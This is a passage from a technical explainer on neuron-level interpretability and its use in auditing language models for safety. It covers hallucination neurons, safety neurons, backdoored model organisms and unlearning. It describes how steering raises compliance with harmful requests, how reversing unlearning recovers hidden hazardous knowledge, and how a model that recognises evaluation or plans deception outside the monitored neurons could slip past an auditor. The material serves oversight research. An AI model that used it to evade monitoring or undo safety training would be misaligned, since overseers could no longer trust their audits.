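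Ladner and Althoff say that methods for tracing circuits in the actual model don't yet scale to frontier language models. Cammarata says that he and his colleagues can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Both can be true, because researchers can know what each neuron does and still be unable to trace how the neurons together produce a complex answer.

### Training models to have cleaner neurons

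Another option is to build models whose neurons are easier to understand. Gao and colleagues do this by limiting connections, because a neuron with few inputs and outputs has less opportunity to mix unrelated things. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models.

To measure the benefit, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when everything else in the model was fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the rest of the model could not do the task well without it.

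Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser improves interpretability but reduces capability. Making the model wider improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. In the circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several neurons that had other functions.

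They tested a way to apply the method to an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with small networks called bridges that translate between the two models' activations. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers. They suggest that training the sparse model only on a narrow set of important tasks could save computation when the dense model is much larger.

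A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), studies individual weights instead of neurons. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models used for comparison.

Korznikov and colleagues instead limit the number of active neurons. Their main model has five layers of 8,192 neurons each, and every layer keeps only its eight strongest activations on each token. At most 40 neurons are therefore active on any token, and reading them at ten seconds each would take less than seven minutes.

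The neurons are also easier to describe. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 random neurons and then used it to sort 20 passages into those that made the neuron fire and those that didn't. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, where guessing would give 50%. A dense model of the same width scored 66.7%, so most of the gain came from the limit on activity rather than the extra neurons. (The silent passages were an easy contrast, as in other tests of this kind, so some of the descriptions may be too broad.)

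Circuits also contained few neurons. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability. Of 15 other prompts, 14 needed 50 neurons or fewer to reach that level, and the median was 12.

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with the same loss, which needed only 1,024. According to the fitted formula, though, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. Korznikov and colleagues consider this increase practical because mixtures of experts already expand their feed-forward layers by more than that. The result is promising, but the models were trained on simple children's stories, and the same relationship may not hold for models that write software or prove theorems.

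Because they knew the correct units in advance, they could also check how well learned replacements recover them. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, each with as many features as the layer has neurons, and found the best match for each neuron's output vector. Although the layer was designed to suit these methods, they recovered the real units only approximately, with an average cosine of 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the sparse autoencoder, where 1 would be a perfect match.

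In a dense layer trained to imitate the sparse one, each neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, which is consistent with superposition. But this dense layer had to copy the specialized neurons of a much wider network. A dense model that learns from text alone could distribute its computation across neurons differently.

### Having AI agents do the reading

People who favor neurons don't expect humans to read 286,000 descriptions. Cammarata proposes running experiments "at agentic scale", with AI agents studying neurons and testing explanations. Agents already do some of this work. They wrote the descriptions in Goodfire's paper, and Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to pick neurons for some of their experiments, with a simple similarity search as the alternative.

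Describing all 1.3 million neurons in the largest Gemma model would cost about $61,000 at the $0.046 per neuron that Choi and colleagues paid in 2024, so price is not a serious objection. If each description is 20 tokens long, the descriptions of the neurons behind a single prediction total 5.7 million tokens. That is a lot of text for one predicted word, but a team of agents could read it, or use attribution scores to skip most of it.

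Reporting the results would be harder for the agents, because the report has to be short enough for someone to act on. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, an agent could interpret every neuron correctly and still be unable to summarize the model accurately. It might give a plausible but inaccurate summary anyway, and the person receiving it could not check it against 286,000 neurons.

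That person could still check its predictions. Gao and colleagues' account of the bracket circuit implied that long nested lists would cause the model to make errors, and they did. If an agent claims to explain how a large model plans a task, the person could similarly ask it to predict a failure that nobody has seen. The failure should also be one that other agents do not predict from the prompt and the model's written reasoning alone.

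## Using neuron records in safety analysis

Safety auditors mostly judge a model by its answers and its written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this may become less effective because newer models do more of their work without writing it out. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. Auditors therefore want evidence from inside the model, and neurons can provide it without extra training.

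In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for four audit tasks in open-weight models: detecting harmful text, steering a model, finding what fine-tuning had changed, and checking whether a model had lost knowledge that someone had tried to remove.

### Detecting harmful text without labels

Researchers usually build a detector by training a classifier on passages that people have labeled harmful or harmless. Shone and Dunlap instead had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons without labeled examples, using the neurons' top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts. An auditor looking for text about poisons could likewise pick neurons that fire on such text, then flag new passages that strongly activate those neurons.

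The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually not as well as trained classifiers. The classifiers probably did better because labels let them learn how much weight to give each signal. Neurons are therefore most useful when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has labeled examples of it yet. They could also find candidates for people to label, and those labels could be used to train a classifier to replace them.

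Labels are still hard to avoid entirely. An auditor can rank passages by activation without them, but has to choose an activation cutoff for raising an alarm, and needs labeled passages to measure how many false alarms that cutoff causes.

False alarms matter a great deal when harmful text is rare. A hypothetical detector catches 95% of harmful passages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The table shows how it would perform on a million passages from a balanced test set and on a million from ordinary traffic.

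| | Half of passages harmful | 1 in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages | 500,000 | 100 |
| Harmful passages flagged | 475,000 | 95 |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10,000 | 19,998 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 98% | 0.5% |

At 30 seconds per alarm, a reviewer would spend about 167 hours finding the 95 harmful passages. Adding a second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, requiring both to fire leaves about 90 correct alarms and 400 false ones, so 18% of the alarms are correct. Two neurons that respond to similar text would probably share many of their false alarms, so the gain would be smaller.

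### Predicting false answers

Other researchers have used labels to find neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for them in six models from 4 to 70 billion parameters. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model each of a large set of trivia questions ten times. Keep 1,000 questions that it always answers correctly and 1,000 that it always gets wrong without admitting that it doesn't know.
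2. Have GPT-4o mark the tokens that contain the answer itself, leaving out filler such as "The answer is".
3. Calculate each neuron's share of its layer's output, averaged over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens.
4. Train a classifier on these shares to recognize the answer tokens of false answers, with a penalty (called L1) that pushes most neurons' weights to exactly zero.

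The neurons that keep a positive weight are the H-Neurons. The share in step 3 is

contribution = |a| × |v| / |feed-forward output|

where a is the activation and |v| is the length of the neuron's output vector. A neuron with an activation of −3 and an output vector of length 0.5, in a layer whose output has length 10, contributes 0.15. This measure makes neurons with different activation scales comparable, but it drops the sign, so it can't distinguish the two poles of a gated neuron.

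The classifiers used at most 0.35 of every 1,000 neurons, and roughly nine neurons in total in Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues then tested them on new trivia questions, on biomedical questions, and on questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine. Half of the answers in each test were false, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in five of the six models, with the accuracy of a classifier built on the same number of random neurons in brackets.

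| Model | Trivia | Biomedical | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

H-Neurons clearly carry information about whether an answer is false. But the paper is too generous in describing them as robust across all these settings, because in Llama-3.1-8B they did worse than guessing on questions about nonexistent things. Random neurons are also an easy baseline to beat. A harder one would be the probability the model gave its own answer, which anyone running the model can read without looking at neurons.

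Such results can be inflated if the same questions appear in both the training and the test data. The *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, a web page that reports a replication, checked for this overlap after identifying 38 H-Neurons among the model's 348,160 neurons. A classifier using these neurons was 77.7% accurate on a test set that overlapped with its training data and 76.5% accurate on 780 answers to questions that were not in that data. The second figure is close to the 76.9% in the original study, so the overlap explains little of the result.

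It is much less clear that these particular neurons are special. If two neurons rise and fall together, the L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and small changes in the data can decide which. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in the same Gemma model in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. Across three question sets, they found 22 H-Neurons, 19 of which had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier had left out. When they repeated the search on resampled training data, two searches typically shared 45% to 69% of the neurons that either had selected. No neuron was selected for all three question sets.

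The replication with 38 neurons also found that its most heavily weighted neuron, number 4288 in layer 20, was an artifact of the penalty, because the classifier selected it at only three of nine penalty strengths. An auditor can therefore trust a group of H-Neurons to detect hallucinations without believing that hallucination takes place in those neurons.

H-Neurons also may not work on kinds of questions other than those used to find them. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained detectors on six subjects in five models and tested each detector on every subject. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer higher than a random right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. AUROC averaged 0.783 on the training subject and 0.563 on the others. In one model, a detector trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually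 scored right answers higher than wrong ones.

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different subjects involve different hallucination neurons, but their tasks differ in more than subject. They include classifying the sentiment of financial news and spotting vulnerable code, where most people would not call a mistake a hallucination. The best transfer was between law and science. The researchers attribute this to shared reasoning, but both tests are multiple choice, which could explain part of the result. Either way, a company should test such a detector on legal questions before using it for them.

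### Steering a model with neurons

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons' output vectors to steer models, and report that they worked about as well as trained methods. A trained steering vector usually comes from examples of the desired behavior and its opposite. A researcher using neurons instead looks for one whose output vector already represents the right concept and adds that vector to the residual stream. This is useful when examples are hard to write, but it doesn't establish that the neuron normally causes the behavior.

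H-Neurons are a good test of whether neurons used for detection can also be used to control a model's behavior. Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by values from 0 to 3 and measured four behaviors: accepting false premises, following misleading context, giving in to a user who doubts a correct answer, and complying with harmful requests. All four generally became more common as the multiplier rose, though not steadily in every model. Raising the multiplier by 1 increased compliance by an average of about 3 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. They infer that H-Neurons reflect a general tendency to go along with the user.

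The replication on Gemma 3 4B supports part of this. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 3 increased the share of questions on which the model followed misleading context by 4.5 percentage points, while scaling random sets of 38 neurons had almost no effect. But 862 of the 1,000 questions got the same result at every setting, so the increase came from the other 138, where the model's behavior was easy to change.

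The replication also shows how easily scoring can go wrong. Under another version of the prompt, stronger scaling appeared to lower compliance because the model began writing out its answers instead of giving the letter that the grading program expected. The number of answers the program couldn't read rose from 9 to 150, and matching these answers by their text raised the compliance rate from 63.6% to 72.1%. On harmful requests, the result depended on the version of the grader. With one version, the rate of harmful replies rose by 2.3 percentage points per unit of scaling. With a later version, applied to the same replies, it rose by 0.46 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

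Turning H-Neurons down does not seem to make models more accurate. Vaddi and Vaddi set them to zero in three models, and the rate of wrong answers changed by only 0.19 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Cavus and colleagues found that zeroing them lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may have had nothing to do with H-Neurons. H-Neurons currently look more useful for detecting wrong answers than for preventing them.

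Another difficulty is that neurons that respond to a demographic attribute can push either toward a stereotype or against it. In July 2026, *Fairness Pruning* used pairs of prompts that differ only in a demographic attribute to find gated neurons that respond differently to the two prompts. Zeroing up to 40 of these neurons in Llama-3.2-1B preserved 99.49% of the model's general abilities, but it shifted bias in both directions because the selection score ignored signs and so did not separate the two kinds of neurons.

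### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has two versions of a model can look for the neurons that changed. This is an older idea, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, used it to study safety training. They took three models of about 7 billion parameters, trained each to follow instructions, and then trained it further to avoid harmful replies. They ran both versions on the same text and ranked every neuron by

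change score = √(average of (activation after − activation before)²)

To test the ranking, they let the model without safety training write replies. At every token, they replaced the activations of the highest-ranked neurons with those of the safety-trained model. Doing this for about 20,000 neurons, or 3% to 6% of the total, recovered more than 90% of the safety-trained model's safety score on the main test. Replacing the activations of the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. On HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests, the method recovered about 81% of the improvement in Llama 2.

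Five training runs with different random seeds gave sets of neurons that overlapped by more than 95%. These sets were far more stable than the H-Neurons, although high overlap is easier to reach with 20,000 neurons than with ten.

The safety neurons overlapped heavily with the neurons that changed when Chen and colleagues trained a model to be more helpful. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the helpful version into the safe version made the safe version more helpful but less safe, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. This could explain why safety training often makes models less helpful. Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier on the safety neurons' activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On four sets of requests it was not trained on, the classifier predicted whether the reply would be harmful with an average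 accuracy of 79.4%. Knowledge of safety-related neurons can also be misused.

Chen and colleagues' experiment could not have found safety mechanisms in attention, because their form of training only rescaled feed-forward activations and left the original weights unchanged. Copying every neuron's activation would therefore have reproduced the safety-trained model exactly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also searched attention layers, counting units there as neurons, and report in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* that most of the safety neurons they found were in those layers. An audit that records only feed-forward neurons would miss those neurons.

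A later paper, *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), uses stricter tests on ten models that process both images and text. A probe first narrows the search to about a thousand candidate neurons. The researchers then replace each candidate's activation with its average and measure how much less likely the model is to refuse a harmful request. A candidate counts only if its effect is in the direction the probe predicted and stands out from the effects of 300 control neurons after a correction for the number of tests. The researchers then repeat the search to find backup neurons that take over when others are changed.

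Shone and Dunlap turned the comparison into a search for hidden behavior. They worked with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known fault so that they can test auditing methods. Theirs had three kinds of fault:

- a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt
- emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in unrelated situations
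- subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, even though the text seems to have nothing to do with the trait

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron in the fine-tuned model has a direct counterpart with the same layer and number in the base model. This makes the two models much easier to compare than separately trained ones. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with its counterpart to find the neurons responsible for the trained behavior, and also built auditing methods that find the behavior from the weights. Working from weights is especially useful for backdoors because the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger.

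In one study, fine-tuning reused functions that neurons already had after pretraining. If this holds generally, an auditor can interpret the changed neurons using descriptions made for the base model instead of writing new ones. It would also help explain emergent misalignment, since strengthening neurons that already have a broad function could easily change responses to prompts unlike those in the fine-tuning data.

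These results are promising, but model organisms are easier to audit than commercial models. Each has a particular fault that someone put there, and the auditor has a clean version for comparison. Ordinary post-training changes many behaviors at once, and outsiders often can't get the model from before post-training.

Comparing versions also misses faults that were there from the start. Gao and colleagues' hallucination detectors still worked when applied to the base versions of the same models. In most of the models, training to follow instructions had also changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. In Mistral-Small-24B, the H-Neurons were on average more stable than about 97% of neurons, so an auditor who began with the neurons that had changed most would have reached them near the end.

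Trained tools are a serious alternative to neuron records. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a residual stream vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. On a benchmark where agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Neuron records take less work to set up. Comparing the two methods on the same misaligned models would show how much the extra training helps.

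### Checking whether unlearning removed the knowledge

Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. Developers often measure it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. A fall in accuracy to about 25%, the level expected from guessing among four answers, suggests that the method worked, but it could also mean that the model still has the facts and something stops it from using them.

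Whether unlearning removes a fact or only blocks access to it matters for safety, because someone may be able to undo a block but can't recover a removed fact. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone unlearning for the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They compared the models' neurons with those of the base model to see how each family of methods lowers accuracy and whether the facts remain. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

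The mechanism behind unlearning that generalizes has been described as similar to a backdoor. In an ordinary backdoor, a trigger switches on a behavior that the model otherwise doesn't show. In this kind of unlearning, the hazardous subject seems to act as the trigger, and the behavior is failing to answer.

An auditor can test for such a block by replacing the activations of the neurons that unlearning altered and asking the questions again. Activations copied from the base model may contain the answer, so a rise in accuracy wouldn't prove that the edited model still had the fact. Setting the neurons to their average activation in the edited model is a cleaner test, because an average over unrelated text is unlikely to contain the answer to a particular question.

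Independent evidence suggests that unlearning often hides facts. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) measured how unlearning one set of facts changed a model's internal vectors, then reversed that change while the model answered questions about a different set it was trained to forget. This brought back part of the forgotten knowledge. Vectors calculated only from English text also worked in other languages, particularly Chinese. The researchers chose the steering strength that recovered the most knowledge, so their figures describe the worst case.

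Another approach is to look for the fact inside the model. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) uses the J-lens to check whether names connected with a forgotten fact are still readable in the middle layers when the model no longer states them. It notes that unlearning may change the geometry of the residual stream while leaving the fact in place. A lens could then miss a fact that is still there. The same caution applies to neurons that an auditor reads through the J-lens, where failing to find a fact is also weaker evidence than finding one.

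Users who ask for their data to be deleted have a related problem, because they need a way to verify the deletion. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) found that none of the eleven methods it tested met all four of its criteria: forgetting the target, keeping other abilities, not revealing which data the model was trained on, and leaving a measurable difference between deleted and retained data in a comparison of the original and edited models.

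### What another team needs to check a finding

An audit finding such as "these 12 neurons detect requests for malware" is hard to check if all that survives is a list of neurons and an accuracy figure. Another team would need a record with at least the following:

- The exact model version, and the version it was compared with. Numerical precision, software and batching belong here too, because batching alone changed many of the replies in the *Neuron Persona Library*.
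- Each neuron's layer, number and pole, and the point in the layer where the activation was measured.
- The full prompts, including any system prompt and chat formatting, with the tokens measured and the rule for combining their activations into one score.
- How the neurons were chosen. This includes how many candidates there were, who or what made the choice, and whether the text used for choosing was kept apart from the text used for testing.
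- The alarm cutoff, with the number of false alarms on ordinary text and not only on a balanced test set.
- For any intervention, the replacement value or steering strength, the results for comparable random neurons, and the effect on unrelated tasks.
- The model's raw replies and the exact grader. The Gemma replication could only discover its grading problems because the replies were still available.
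- Results from repeating the search on resampled data, and a list of other neurons with closely matching activations.
- The tests that failed, since ten attempts with one success mean something different from one attempt with one success.

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks as a minimum for any claim to have located a behavior in a few neurons. These include resampling the data, looking for closely matching neurons, and comparing interventions on the chosen neurons with interventions on random ones. They didn't test whether changing H-Neurons damages the model's general abilities, and they call that test the most important follow-up for anyone who wants to intervene on such neurons.

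### What a quiet neuron can't show

Suppose an auditor finds a neuron that fires on text about deceiving people, and it stays quiet on 10,000 test prompts. If the prompts are a random sample of what users send, the auditor can be 95% confident that the neuron fires on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of them, because

(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 5%

On a service that receives a million prompts a day, that still allows 300 firings a day. The calculation covers only prompts like those in the sample, so a backdoor trigger missing from the sample could make the neuron fire every time.

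The inactivity of a neuron associated with deception doesn't establish that a model has no intention to deceive. The model could plan a false statement using other neurons, attention, or a combination of neurons that each have harmless descriptions. The neuron's description may also be too broad, if the neuron responds to stories about con artists but not to the model's own false statements. Many H-Neurons have close substitutes, and neurons related to deception may have them too.

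The test itself can also affect the result. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found internal signs that the model recognized, without saying so, that it was being evaluated. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, inactive neurons during the test are poor evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

A deception neuron's firing also has to be interpreted, since the model may be summarizing a spy novel or refusing to help with a scam. To connect the firing with a lie, an auditor would have to show that the model had the correct information, that it gave a false answer anyway, and that changing the neuron's activation changed the answer.

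Inactive neurons are more informative if the auditor has seen the same neurons fire when the fault is present. The auditor could fine-tune a copy of the model to deceive users in a known way and confirm that the chosen neurons fire before checking them in the original. If they also stay inactive in the copy, their inactivity in the original is no evidence that the original is honest.
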